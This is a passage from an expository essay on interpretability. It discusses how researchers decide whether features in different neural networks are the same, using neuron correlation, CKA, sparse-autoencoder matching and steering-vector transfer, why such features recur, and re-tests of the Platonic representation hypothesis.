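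| Indispensable categories (Magnus) | Predictions and explanations in a stated domain that succeed with the class and do worse without it | A rival classification that omits the class and does equally well |
| Conventionalism (Goodman) | Only that the class is useful for some purpose, since there are no natural kinds to match | Nothing could show that the class was unnatural, only that it was not useful |

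## When two networks have the same feature, and how often they do

To test whether a class of features is a natural kind, researchers must first decide which features belong to it. To do this across two networks, they need a standard for when a neuron or direction in one is the same feature as a neuron or direction in the other. Comparing weights helps little, because weights differ between training runs. Researchers have used four standards: whether two features respond to the same inputs, belong to layers with the same geometry, match as entries in learned dictionaries, or have the same effect when someone intervenes on them. Published estimates of how much recurs range from about one neuron in eighty to almost perfect agreement between layers, and much of that variation comes from the choice of standard.

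### Neurons that respond to the same inputs

The simplest standard is to show both networks the same inputs and check whether two neurons are active on the same ones. The usual measure is the Pearson correlation. If $u_i$ is the activation of neuron $i$ in one network and $v_j$ that of neuron $j$ in the other, with means $\mu$ and standard deviations $\sigma$, then

$$\rho_{ij} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\left[(u_i-\mu_i)(v_j-\mu_j)\right]}{\sigma_i\,\sigma_j}.$$

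The correlation between two neurons' activations equals 1 when they rise and fall in exact proportion, and 0 when they have no linear relation. It does not depend on scale, so a neuron can match one whose activations are all ten times larger.

Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015), in *Convergent Learning*, applied this measure to four image classifiers closely based on AlexNet. They trained all four on ImageNet from different random weights, and all reached almost the same accuracy, between 58.65 and 58.84 per cent. For each unit in one network, they then found the most correlated unit in the same layer of another. In the first layer, the best pairs had correlations near 1, so some features had nearly exact counterparts. The worst pairs had correlations of about 0.3, so some features seemed to belong to one network only.

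When Li and colleagues required that no two units share a partner, most of the well-matched units kept the partner they had, but some units were paired with ones almost unrelated to them. Li and colleagues suggested that two networks may use different numbers of units for the same job. If one network has six units for faces and the other has five, one of the six has no face unit left to pair with. They also found that groups of units in different networks often covered the same subspace even though the individual units did not match.

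Nine years later, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, asked the same question about text. They compared five versions of GPT2-medium that differed only in their random seed, using 100 million tokens (words or pieces of words). For each neuron in one model they found the highest correlation with any neuron in each of the other four. The best of many thousands of candidates will look respectable by luck, so they subtracted a baseline. They mixed the neurons in each layer of the other model with a random matrix, roughly a rotation of the layer, and found the best correlation with any of the mixtures. The average difference is the neuron's excess correlation,

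$$\varrho_i = \frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{m\in M}\left(\max_j \rho^{\,m}_{ij} - \max_j \bar\rho^{\,m}_{ij}\right),$$

where $M$ is the set of other models and $\bar\rho$ is the correlation with a mixture.

Gurnee and colleagues counted a neuron as universal if its excess correlation was above 0.5. Only 1,253 of the 98,304 neurons in GPT2-medium met this threshold, about 1.3 per cent. The share was similar in Pythia-160M and 4.16 per cent in GPT2-small. They acknowledged that there is "no principled threshold", and a lower one would have counted more neurons as universal. But they also kept the architecture and training data fixed, which should make matches as common as possible.

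If neurons were an arbitrary choice of coordinates, random mixtures of them would match about as well as single neurons do, and the excess over this baseline would be near zero for every neuron, even if the two models contained exactly the same information. The 1.3 per cent is therefore an estimate of the share of neurons that have a single neuron as their counterpart in the other model. It would not include a feature that one model represents in a single neuron and the other spreads over five.

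The neurons that passed also tended to have large weights and strongly negative input biases, and they were usually off but occasionally very active. Many were easy to interpret. One was active almost exactly when the previous token contained a comma, and others responded to a particular letter or to medical text. The large weights are better evidence of a natural kind than the rare, strong activations, because the matching procedure did not use the weights. The activations may partly reflect the procedure, since a neuron that responds to one thing is easier to match than one that responds to many unrelated things.

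*Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, a 2025 follow-up on five GPT-2 models, tracked universal neurons through training. More than 80 per cent of the neurons that were universal at one checkpoint were still universal at later ones, and switching universal neurons off significantly raised the model's error. The rise in error shows that these neurons matter to the model's performance, but showing that two matched neurons do the same job would require comparing the effects of removing each one.

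Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, compared models from different families, which differ in design and training data as well as in seed. Their language models came from the Pythia, GPT-2, OPT and Qwen-2.5 families and had between roughly 100 million and 30 billion parameters. They counted two neurons as a match if each was the other's most correlated partner. The number of matches grew as a power of the number of neurons, with an exponent between about 0.5 and 0.7. At that rate, a fifty-fold increase from 40,000 neurons to 2 million yields only seven to fifteen times as many matches. Larger models therefore share more neurons, but a smaller fraction of their total. The exponents were in the same range for vision models, even though each comparison paired a model that generates images with one trained for a different task.

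Dravid and colleagues checked that their procedure alone was not producing the trend. Untrained networks gave few matches. When they shuffled the inputs for one model, so that they were correlating activations on unrelated text, the matches fell to between about 20 and 100. The number did not grow steadily with model size in either case. However, their rule sets no minimum correlation, so two neurons can be each other's best match without being much alike. Their counts are therefore not comparable with the 1.3 per cent that Gurnee and colleagues found.

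### The same layer in different coordinates

Matching neuron to neuron can miss features that are plainly there. Suppose a layer of network A has two units, $a_1$ and $a_2$, which vary independently with mean zero and variance 1. Let $a_1$ indicate curves and $a_2$ fur. The same layer of network B has the units

$$b_1 = \frac{a_1+a_2}{\sqrt2}, \qquad b_2 = \frac{a_1-a_2}{\sqrt2}.$$

These also have variance 1. The covariance of $a_1$ and $b_1$ is $1/\sqrt2$, so their correlation is about 0.71, and the other pairings have the same correlation, except that one is negative. No unit in B is a good match for A's curve unit. But B still contains the curve signal, because $(b_1+b_2)/\sqrt2 = a_1$, so any later layer can recover it by adding the two units together. The networks hold the same information in coordinates that differ by a rotation and a flip.

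The mismatch gets worse as the layer gets wider. If B spreads each of 64 such signals evenly over 64 units, with a suitable pattern of plus and minus signs, the best correlation between units drops to $1/\sqrt{64}$, or 0.125. Researchers who matched single units would conclude that the two networks had almost nothing in common.

Linear centred kernel alignment, usually shortened to CKA, avoids this problem by comparing how the two networks arrange a set of inputs relative to one another. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, introduced it for comparing networks. Let $X$ be a table of network A's activations, with one row for each input and one column for each unit, and let $Y$ be the same for B. After subtracting the mean from every column,

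$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\lVert Y^{\top}X\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^{\top}X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^{\top}Y\rVert_F},$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The table $XX^{\top}$ contains a similarity score for every pair of inputs according to A, and $YY^{\top}$ does the same for B. *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025) describes CKA as the cosine of the angle between these two tables. It is 1 when the networks agree, up to an overall scale, about how similar every pair of inputs is.

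In the example with two units and $n$ inputs, $X^{\top}X$ and $Y^{\top}Y$ both equal $n$ times the identity matrix, so each has size $\sqrt2\,n$ and the denominator is $2n^2$. The four entries of $Y^{\top}X$ are all $n/\sqrt2$ or $-n/\sqrt2$, and their squares sum to $2n^2$. CKA is therefore exactly 1, although the best match between units is 0.71. The same holds for the layer with 64 units.

Kornblith and colleagues wanted a measure that ignored rotations but not every reversible linear change. A measure that ignores all such changes gives every representation the same score once a layer has at least as many units as there are test inputs. They also proposed a sanity check: if two networks of the same design are trained from different seeds, a good measure should rate each layer of one as most similar to the corresponding layer of the other. In ten small image classifiers, their measure,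 linear CKA, matched layers correctly 99.3 per cent of the time. Five scores based on canonical correlation, an older technique, did so between 1.4 and 15.1 per cent of the time. The advantage was much smaller in transformers, the design behind current language models, where all the measures did reasonably well. CKA also rose towards 1 in wider networks.

Two networks can have a high CKA and still differ in some features, because the measure gives most weight to the directions in which activations vary most. In the last hidden layer of two of these classifiers, the shared part had only about ten dimensions, the number of categories the networks were learning to tell apart. One network could lack a feature that responds to something rare, and the score would hardly change.

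CKA can also be low when every unit has a perfect match. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) includes a proof that two networks can compute the same function while their linear CKA tends to zero, because they duplicate different units. For example, network A might have ten copies of the curve unit and one of the fur unit, while network B has one copy of the curve unit and ten of the fur unit. Later weights can make up for the difference, so both networks can give the same outputs. Every unit in either network has a partner in the other with a correlation of 1, but with $k$ copies, CKA is $2k/(k^2+1)$, which is about 0.2 for ten copies.

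So neither standard is a stricter version of the other. In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) call one criterion stronger than another if every pair of models that passes the first also passes the second. Some criteria can't be ranked this way, and even when they can, a pair of models can pass the weaker one and fail the stronger. For example, suppose each input has the same nearest neighbours in two networks, but one network stretches the larger distances more than the other. A test that compares nearest neighbours will find no difference, while CKA may fall. Shi and colleagues use these differences between criteria to explain why studies of the Platonic representation hypothesis, the claim that capable models converge on a shared representation of the world, reach conflicting conclusions about the same models.

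CKA is also limited as a standard for features because it gives one number for a whole layer. That number doesn't show which direction in B corresponds to the curve unit in A. It also doesn't show whether the real features are $a_1$ and $a_2$ or $b_1$ and $b_2$, since the score is perfect either way.

### Matching the entries of two dictionaries

Sparse autoencoders give researchers candidate features that need not line up with neurons, so they seem a natural way around the rotation problem. In *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024) compared dictionaries from eight pairs of language models. They ran the same text through both models in a pair and matched each entry in one dictionary with the entry in the other whose activations correlated best with it. They then tested whether the matched entries were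 arranged similarly in both models. For example, if the entries for "king" and "queen" are close together in one model, they should also be close in the other.

The researchers used two measures of similarity. The first, SVCCA, drops the directions with little variance and averages the best correlations between the two models' linear combinations of the remaining directions. The second correlates the distances between entries in one model with the corresponding distances in the other. For middle layers of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, SVCCA was 0.70, compared with 0.009 when the researchers paired entries at random. The distance measure was 0.195, compared with 0.0004. Both results are far above chance, but the distance measure suggests a much looser resemblance.

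Lan and colleagues also looked at groups of entries that respond to related words. For one layer in each of two pairs of models they obtained these SVCCA scores:

| Group | Pythia-70m and 160m: entries | Paired | Random | Gemma-1-2B and Gemma-2-2B: entries | Paired | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 228 | 0.59 | 0.05 | 228 | 0.46 | 0.06 |
| Calendar | 126 | 0.65 | 0.07 | 105 | 0.54 | 0.07 |
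| Nature | 46 | 0.50 | 0.12 | 51 | 0.30 | 0.11 |
| Countries | 32 | 0.72 | 0.14 | 21 | 0.39 | 0.17 |
| People and roles | 31 | 0.50 | 0.15 | 36 | 0.66 | 0.15 |
| Emotions | 24 | 0.83 | 0.15 | 35 | 0.60 | 0.12 |

The random scores are higher for the smaller groups, so the scores of 0.83 and 0.59 don't show that emotions are more universal than time. The result for countries in the Gemma models was not statistically significant at the usual threshold.

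These scores cover only the pairs that passed several filters. Lan and colleagues removed pairs whose strongest activations were on punctuation, spaces or padding, pairs that shared no keyword among their top five tokens, and cases where several entries had the same partner. The filters left 10 to 30 per cent of the pairs in most comparisons, and only 7 per cent in one comparison of two Llama models. Discarding bad pairs makes sense for testing whether matched features are arranged alike, but it can't show how many features have a match. Lan and colleagues conclude that a notable fraction of features are specific to one dictionary.

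The sample of text was also small. For the Pythia models it had about 30,000 tokens, while each dictionary had 32,768 entries. Two unrelated entries would have been perfectly correlated if both happened to be active on the same single token and no others. Somewhat reassuringly, the researchers report that using other texts and other numbers of tokens did not change their results drastically.

Since then, researchers have increasingly trained one dictionary on several models at once, so that they don't have to match entries afterwards. One such tool is the crosscoder, which *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) uses to compare stages in the training of a language model. It has a separate encoder and decoder for each model but only one list of coefficients, so every entry has a direction in each model and the same activation in all of them. To see whether an entry is shared, researchers compare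 the lengths of its directions. With two models, they can compute

$$r = \frac{\lVert d_B\rVert}{\lVert d_A\rVert + \lVert d_B\rVert},$$

where $d_A$ and $d_B$ are the entry's directions. A value near 0 or 1 means that only one model makes much use of the entry, and a value near one half means that both do.

Researchers still have to decide how similar two features must be to count as the same. *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (2026) compared base models with versions that had gone through alignment training. The researchers forced 6 per cent of the entries to be shared, to make the crosscoder less likely to describe common structure with entries that belonged to only one model. They then fitted a statistical mixture to the scores to set the threshold for "shared". Both choices are sensible, but they make the number of shared features depend partly on the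 crosscoder's settings.

*One Adapter Pair per Model* (2026) used adapters to translate the activations of four language models into a common space, then trained a single sparse autoencoder there without identifying which model each activation came from. The autoencoder had 32,768 entries, of which 32 were active for any input. When two models read the same text, the entries they shared made up 59% to 61% of those active in either model, or about 24 of each model's 32. A fifth model, OLMo, overlapped with the others just as much, although it had no part in training the autoencoder. One entry responded to cardinal numbers in every model, and another to words for nationalities. This agreement is striking, but the adapters are meant to make the models comparable, and a flexible enough adapter could create some of the agreement itself.

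Any estimate of how often features recur across models also depends on how stable the dictionaries are, because two dictionaries trained on the same activations can differ. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026), the share of entries that matched between two training seeds fell from 91.8 per cent with 512 entries to 54.5 per cent with 32,768.

### Interventions that work in another network

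The first three standards compare what features respond to and how they are arranged. Someone who wants to use a feature to control a model also needs to know what that feature does. The most direct test is to find an intervention that works in one network, translate it into the coordinates of another, and see whether it has the same effect there.

Researchers first tried this with whole layers. Gurnee and colleagues cite work from 2021 that joined the early layers of one network to the later layers of another through a linear map and lost little performance. More recent studies use steering vectors, which are directions added to a model's activations to change its behaviour. *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis* (2025) made these vectors by comparing a small model's activations on prompts that show some behaviour with those on prompts that don't. It then transferred them to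 a larger model using a linear map learned from the two models' activations.

Suppose the map estimates B's activation as $Mh_A + c$, where $h_A$ is A's activation on the same input. Steering A by adding $\delta$ to $h_A$ changes the estimate by $M\delta$, so the corresponding steering vector for B is $M\delta$, without the constant $c$. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) follows this rule. The 2025 paper also adds $c$ to the translated vector, so every transferred vector contains the same extra term, whatever behaviour is being steered.

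In the rotation example, the rule turns A's curve direction $(1,0)$ into $(1/\sqrt2,\,1/\sqrt2)$. Adding $1/\sqrt2$ to each of B's two units raises the curve signal and leaves the fur signal unchanged. The intervention carries over perfectly, although no unit in B matches A's curve unit.

A different rule applies to a probe, which is a direction $w$ that researchers use to detect a property by checking whether $w\cdot h_A$ is high. To use the probe on B, they have to translate B's activations into A's space with a second map, $M'$. Since $w\cdot M'h_B = (M'^{\top}w)\cdot h_B$, the right probe for B is $M'^{\top}w$. The two maps are not inverses when the models have different widths, so a single direction in A may become one direction in B for detecting a property and another for causing it, though the two are the same if the map is a pure rotation. A researcher looking for "the same feature"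 in B may therefore have to specify whether she wants to detect or change it.

*Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* (2025) reports moving steering vectors from Llama 3 models with 1 and 3 billion parameters to the version with 8 billion, and between GPT-2 models. The method maps one model to another using their token vectors, which turn each model's final activations into scores for tokens. The transferred steering vectors usually affected behaviour in much the same way as the originals. The method requires the token vectors to have a similar arrangement in both models, so success within one family may not extend to models from different companies.

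A successful transfer is better evidence than a high correlation if the map was built without reference to the behaviour. In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, the maps are built without the texts about the concept, so a direction can work in the second model only if both models encode the concept along directions that the map pairs up. The paper also points out that this tests what a direction does in the second model, not whether the two representations are identical. A steering vector may also combine several features. For example, a vector that makes a model more sycophantic might increase agreement, flattery and politeness together. If it worked in another model, that would show that the combination transfers, but not that each feature has a counterpart there.

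Entries from two dictionaries can point in nearly the same direction but have different effects on the output, even when both dictionaries were trained on the same model. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) therefore recommends reporting both how many matched entries point in nearly the same direction and how many have the same effect on the output when removed. In the vision model DINOv2, the share with the same effect rose from layer 6 to layer 11.

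### Which features researchers compare, and with what baseline

The way researchers select features can produce much of the recurrence they find. *The Platonic brain bridge hypothesis* (2026) compared sparse features from three models that handle several kinds of input, using material from the television series *Friends*. From each model, the researchers selected between 184 and 190 features that aligned with human brain activity, then paired them between models. The average correlation was between 0.51 and 0.53, compared with about 0.04 for random sets of the same size drawn from the remaining features.

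The comparison shows that the brain-aligned features resemble one another far more than arbitrary features do, but it is very little evidence of how many other features recur. Features that follow the same brain signals will tend to follow one another, so selecting them for that property makes a high correlation likely. The random sets, meanwhile, would have scored badly even if every feature recurred. Suppose each dictionary had 10,000 entries and every entry had an exact match in the other. Two random draws of 185 entries would contain only about three matching pairs ($185^2/10{,}000\approx3.4$), so almost every feature would be paired with one that was not its match.

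The chance baseline needs as much care as the selection. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) shows that many similarity scores rise as networks get wider, even for unrelated networks given the same inputs. A researcher who compared raw scores could mistake this rise for convergence in larger models. To correct for it, researchers can shuffle one network's inputs many times, record the resulting scores, and count only the similarity above those scores. In the paper's tests on random noise, this correction reduced all the scores to zero.

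Shi and colleagues found that such a correction can mislead too. Many studies compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best score. How high this score gets by chance depends on how many dimensions the activations effectively occupy, which can change with model size. In the LLaMA-1 family, correcting the best score changed the trend with model size from 0.68 to −0.85. When Shi and colleagues compared fixed layers, using the preprocessing from the original work on the Platonic hypothesis, the trend with language-model size kept its direction after correction. They conclude that global convergence is still an open question.

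Different baselines also rule out different explanations. Shuffled inputs show how much agreement arises by chance, and untrained networks show how much comes from the architecture and the data before any learning. *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (2026) covers 162 models and uses noise, untrained networks and the raw pixels of the images as baselines. Pure noise received an average universality score of 0.030, because the method sets its threshold so that about 5 per cent of chance comparisons pass. The pixels help to address the objection that the models agree only because the images have a few dominant patterns. A feature that recurs because it copies such a pattern owes little to training.

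### Vehicle and content

Researchers sometimes disagree about whether two features are the same because one compares vehicles, the internal states that represent something, and another compares contents, the things those states represent. *What the hell is a representation, anyway?* illustrates the distinction with a map, where the lines are the vehicle and the territory is the content.

Two features can have the same content but different vehicles. In the rotation example, both networks represent curves, but A uses one unit and B uses the sum of two. Gurnee and colleagues draw a similar distinction between representational universality, where networks contain the same information, and implementation universality, where individual components do the same specialised job. A and B have only representational universality.

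Conversely, two networks can use neurons with identical responses for different purposes. Suppose two image classifiers each contain a neuron with the same incoming weights, active whenever an image contains dense, fine strands. Later layers in the first network use it to recognise dogs, and later layers in the second use it to recognise carpets. The two neurons respond identically to every image, so their correlation is 1, and they count as the same feature if features are compared by their responses.

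Whether the two neurons differ in content depends on what gives a vehicle its content. Williams and colleagues list several possibilities, including its relation to the inputs, the system's behaviour, the training examples and other vehicles. If content depends on the inputs, both neurons represent fine strands, but if it depends on behaviour, one represents fur and the other carpet pile. Suppressing the neurons would expose this difference, because the first network would become worse at recognising dogs and the second worse at recognising carpets.

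Williams and colleagues also mention theories on which content depends on a structural correspondence between a system's internal activity and the outside world. On such a theory, similar geometry in two networks would be evidence of similar content even if none of their neurons matched. CKA would then help show what the networks represent, but not which of their parts represent it.

### Which standard a natural kind needs

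CKA compares whole layers, but the members of a kind must be individual features, so CKA cannot be the standard for deciding whether features belong to the same kind. Researchers can still use it to judge whether a map between two layers is worth looking for.

The rotation example shows that matching by neuron is sometimes too strict, but the coordinates are not arbitrary everywhere. Suppose that on some input $a_1=1$ and $a_2=-1$, so that $b_1=0$ and $b_2=\sqrt2$. If the next step is a ReLU, network A sets its fur signal to zero. Network B has no negative values, so the ReLU changes nothing and a later layer can still recover a fur signal of −1. The two networks held the same information before the ReLU but not after it. It therefore matters which signals a network puts in single neurons where a nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately. In other places, such as the word embeddings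 whose coordinates Elhage and colleagues showed to be arbitrary, it is better to compare directions that correspond under a map.

Causal role is closer to what a natural kind requires, because people classify features to predict what those features will do. Also, only an intervention can show whether a class has the causal core that Khalidi's account requires. But if different circuits had the same effect on a network's answers, classifying features by causal role alone could group them into one false kind, just as the name "jade" groups two different minerals.

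A researcher can use one standard to pick out the members of a class and treat agreement on the others as a discovery. Gurnee and colleagues, for example, matched neurons by their responses and found that the matched neurons had large weights. Researchers could also remove each neuron in a matched pair from its own model and check whether the same predictions get worse.

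## Why features recur

Features in two networks could match for several reasons, and the reason affects whether they form a natural kind. Boyd's account requires a mechanism that keeps a cluster of properties together. Slater's does not, but even on his account, anyone extending a finding to a new network needs to know which changes the similarity will survive, and its cause is the best guide to that. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin et al., 2026) lists representations common to many models among the phenomena that a theory of training should explain. It compares them with critical phenomena in physics, where very different materials behave alike near a phase transition.

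### Candidate causes

Features may recur because networks learn about the same world. Photographs contain edges because objects have boundaries, so a network that learns from photographs benefits from detecting edges, whoever took the pictures. A narrower explanation is that many models learn from the same files and may pick up accidental patterns in them, such as photographers' habit of centring the subject. Li, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Causes of Representational Similarity in Machine Learning Models*, point out that GPT, Llama, PaLM and other language models all learned from parts of Common Crawl, a huge archive of web pages.

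Architecture can also make features similar across networks, partly through its symmetries, which are changes to the weights that leave every output unchanged. One example is swapping two neurons in a layer along with their weights. Where the coordinates are arbitrary, as in word embeddings, features should recur only up to a change of coordinates, unless training favours particular coordinates. Individual neurons should match more often where a ReLU acts on each one separately.

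Networks may share features because of how they are trained. Gradient descent, the usual method of adjusting weights in small steps to reduce error, tends to find simple solutions among the many that fit the data, so it could produce the same features repeatedly even if others would work equally well. The task may also require certain features, since a network can't tell dogs from cats unless its internal activity differs between the two.

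If each cause acted alone, recurrence would respond to experiments like this:

| Candidate cause | Recurrence should survive a change of | Recurrence should fall with a change of |
|---|---|---|
| Structure in the world | Data source, architecture or training procedure | The part of the world, or the scale, that the data record |
| Shared training data | Architecture, seed or training procedure | Data source, even if both sources record the same things |
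| Architecture and its symmetries | Data or task | Network design |
| Preference for simple solutions | Data source or seed | Training procedure, even if the final outputs are identical |
| Demands of the task | Data source or training procedure | Labels or objective, even if the inputs are identical |

Several causes probably act together, but some results limit the possibilities. Gurnee and colleagues compared GPT2 models that differed only in their random seeds and found that few neurons matched, so the same data, architecture, task and training procedure do not determine what most individual neurons do. Dravid and colleagues found few matches between untrained networks, which suggests that architecture without learning contributes little.

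### Varying the data and the task

Li, Vu and colleagues ran controlled experiments on two of these causes. To test the effect of data, they trained pairs of networks with the same design on equally large training sets, and varied the fraction of examples the two sets shared from none to all. They used image classifiers, networks that compress and rebuild images, and small language models, with ten pairs of image models and six pairs of text models for each dataset. CKA, which measures how similarly two networks arrange the same inputs, generally rose with the overlap. This held for both familiar and unfamiliar kinds of test data, though some of the compressing networks did not follow the trend.

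Sharing particular examples therefore affects how similar networks become. But even the networks with no examples in common learned the same categories from two parts of one collection. The experiment can't show how much of their remaining similarity came from the habits of whoever assembled the collection and how much from the things in the pictures.

To vary only the task, the researchers built a set of images, each containing a coloured shape and a digit, and trained both networks on it. At the lowest level of overlap between the tasks, one network learned to name the shape and the other the digit. At the next level, each learned two attributes, with one in common. At the highest, both learned shape, digit and colour. The similarity between the networks' representations, measured by CKA, rose at each step.

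This is good evidence that the data are not the only cause. However, the tasks also became harder, from 8 and 10 categories for the first pair of networks to 800 each for the last pair. A network with 800 categories has to preserve more information about each image, and that alone might make it more like other networks. A useful control would compare two networks trained on equally hard tasks that had nothing in common.

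The researchers also calculated the mutual information between overlap and similarity, which measures how much knowing one reveals about the other. It was 0.360 for data, 0.566 for task and 0.747 when both varied together. These figures do not show that the task has a larger effect than the data, because a high value can come from a small but very predictable effect, and the experiments used different datasets. For two kinds of image classifier, CKA on familiar images fell instead of rising when the networks shared more categories and more data. All the networks were small, and each pair had the same architecture, so the experiments do not show how the effects of data and task compare with the effect of changing the architecture.

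### The same image from different networks

Other evidence comes from comparing networks that behave the same way but were produced differently. In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) studied small networks that each draw one picture. Such a network takes a pixel's coordinates and distance from the centre and returns a colour, so running it on every pixel produces the whole picture. Researchers can also plot any hidden neuron's response to every possible input as a picture, which would be infeasible with a language model.

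In the Picbreeder experiment, people repeatedly picked images they found interesting, and an evolutionary algorithm altered the networks that produced them. One of the resulting networks draws a skull. Kumar and colleagues used gradient descent to train another network to draw the same skull. The two networks gave the same output but were very different inside. Many neurons in the evolved networks corresponded to meaningful parts of the image, while in the trained networks the parts that handled a single concept were disconnected, and parts with unrelated functions interfered with one another. Kumar and colleagues call the trained networks' structure a fractured entangled representation and the evolved networks' structure a unified factored representation.

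*Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) reports that changing a single weight tends to alter the picture as a whole in a meaningful way if the network evolved, and to alter it incoherently if gradient descent trained the network. Two networks can therefore agree on every input and still respond differently to the same kind of intervention.

The demands of a task therefore don't determine the features that meet them, at least for a task this simple. This result is stronger than a finding of equal accuracy, since two equally accurate classifiers may make different mistakes. But it is limited evidence against recurrence, because two networks trained by gradient descent might still resemble each other. Kumar and colleagues suspect that any search for one fixed objective, not just gradient descent, may produce fracture, though they have shown this only in a toy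 setting. If large language models are fractured in the same way, a researcher looking for an addition feature may find several partial ones, each active in different contexts, and another model may split addition up differently.

### The Platonic representation hypothesis

In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) go furthest in attributing recurring features to the world that networks learn about. They hold that networks with different objectives, data and kinds of input are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name comes from Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of things. Images and sentences correspond to the shadows, and the hypothesis is that models increasingly recover the reality behind them.

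Their main measure compares neighbours. Take $n$ images with captions. For each pair $i$, find the $k$ images that a vision model places closest to image $i$, and the $k$ captions that a language model places closest to caption $i$. If $\mathcal{N}^{a}_k(i)$ and $\mathcal{N}^{b}_k(i)$ are the two sets of neighbours, the score is

$$s=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{\left|\mathcal{N}^{a}_k(i)\cap\mathcal{N}^{b}_k(i)\right|}{k}.$$

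A score of 1 means every pair has the same neighbours in both models. Two unrelated models would average $k/(n-1)$, which is about 0.01 for ten neighbours among 1,024 pairs.

Huh and colleagues compared 78 vision models that differed in architecture, objective and training data. Those that did well on a wide range of visual tasks resembled one another more closely than the weaker ones did. The researchers then compared vision models with language models on Wikipedia images and captions, and found that better language models resembled vision models more closely. They also arranged colours by how often the colours occur together in images, and again by how language models represent the words for them. Both arrangements roughly matched the way people perceive colours.

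They also gave a mathematical argument for one idealised case. Some networks learn by telling observations that occur close together from pairs drawn at random. Under suitable assumptions, the best such network gives two observations $x_a$ and $x_b$ the similarity

$$\langle f(x_a),f(x_b)\rangle=\log\frac{P(x_a\mid x_b)}{P(x_a)}+c.$$

Here $P(x_a\mid x_b)$ is the probability of finding $x_a$ near a given $x_b$, and $c$ is a constant. If $x_a$ turns up near $x_b$ twenty times as often as it does overall, the logarithm is about 3. If every event produces exactly one image and one caption, and each image or caption could have come from only one event, then images occur together exactly as often as the matching captions do, so the two networks learn the same similarities.

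Real captions break this assumption, since "a dog on a beach" fits countless photographs. Huh and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that two models may agree only as far as their inputs contain the same information. They found that the models agreed more when the captions were more detailed.

"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" proposes three pressures to explain convergence outside the idealised case. The multitask scaling hypothesis is that fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few. The capacity hypothesis is that larger models are more likely to find the best representation, if there is one. The simplicity bias hypothesis is that networks prefer simple solutions, and larger networks do so more strongly. The paper argues for these pressures but does not test them separately. The capacity hypothesis also assumes much of what it should explain, because if several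 quite different representations worked equally well, larger models would have no single best one to converge on.

The highest agreement between vision and language models was only 0.16. This is about sixteen times chance, but the models still shared fewer than two neighbours in ten. Huh and colleagues left open whether the remaining gap was noise or a real difference. They added that robotics models had not yet converged in the same way, that systems for a single narrow task might never converge, and that researchers may favour designs that mimic human thinking.

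### Re-tests of the hypothesis

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* applies its correction for chance similarity to 204 pairs of vision and language models. The correlation between linear CKA and the language model's ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 after the correction, while the corresponding figure for shared neighbours stayed near 0.85. The paper therefore proposes an "Aristotelian" hypothesis that models converge on which inputs are neighbours but not on the distances between them. The CKA result is less secure than the one for neighbours, because Shi and colleagues found that whether such corrections change the trend can depend on which layers one compares.

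In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) doubt that the agreement about neighbours is as local as it sounds. Among only 1,024 image-caption pairs, a photograph of a car may have no close neighbour, so its nearest neighbour in both models may be the same vaguely related picture. Among millions of pairs, the two models can have sensible but different nearest neighbours, such as a car in the same pose for the vision model and a caption about the same make of car for the language model.

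In tests by Koepke and colleagues, the score between vision and language models for ten neighbours fell from 0.135 with 1,024 pairs to 0.008 with 15 million. Two vision models, or two language models, still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 on large collections, so the measure could still detect agreement at that scale. When they instead set the neighbourhood at 1 per cent of the collection, agreement between vision and language hardly changed as the collection grew. Ten neighbours among 1,024 is also about 1 per cent, so the two re-tests are compatible. Vision and language models both put cars near cars, but the evidence that they arrange the cars in the same way is much weaker.

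Koepke and colleagues also checked the original forecast that better language models would agree more with vision models. Across 55 language models, the trend partly continued when they measured ability by word prediction and common sense. It did not hold when they used tests of reasoning and knowledge, where the old trend line predicted the newer models' agreement less accurately than those models' average did. They kept the vision model fixed in each comparison, so agreement might still grow if both kinds of model improved together.

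Richer descriptions did not close the gap either. The researchers used captions of up to 500 words and compared each vision-language score with the agreement between two vision models. The vision-language score was 83 to 92 per cent as high when measured by CKA, which mostly reflects a few broad directions of variation, but only 51 to 58 per cent as high when measured by the full ranking of distances. Lengthening the captions beyond 100 to 250 words increased agreement only slightly.

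*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) points out that these scores depend on the test inputs as well as the models. *Modulating Cross-Modal Convergence with Single-Stimulus, Intra-Modal Dispersion* (2026) reports that the choice of images can raise or lower the agreement between vision and language models. A trend in one set of photographs is therefore weak evidence about reality in general. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) offers a more modest reading of the hypothesis, that models converge on a statistical model of whatever structure produces their data. The stronger claim that they represent the same reality also requires an account of what gives an internal state its content.

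The re-tests offer more support for a catalogue of broad categories, such as vehicles and animals, than for one of finer distinctions. But they can't show whether even broad categories recur because of how the world is structured or because of how the data was selected, since people chose both the photographs and the words.

### Natural latents

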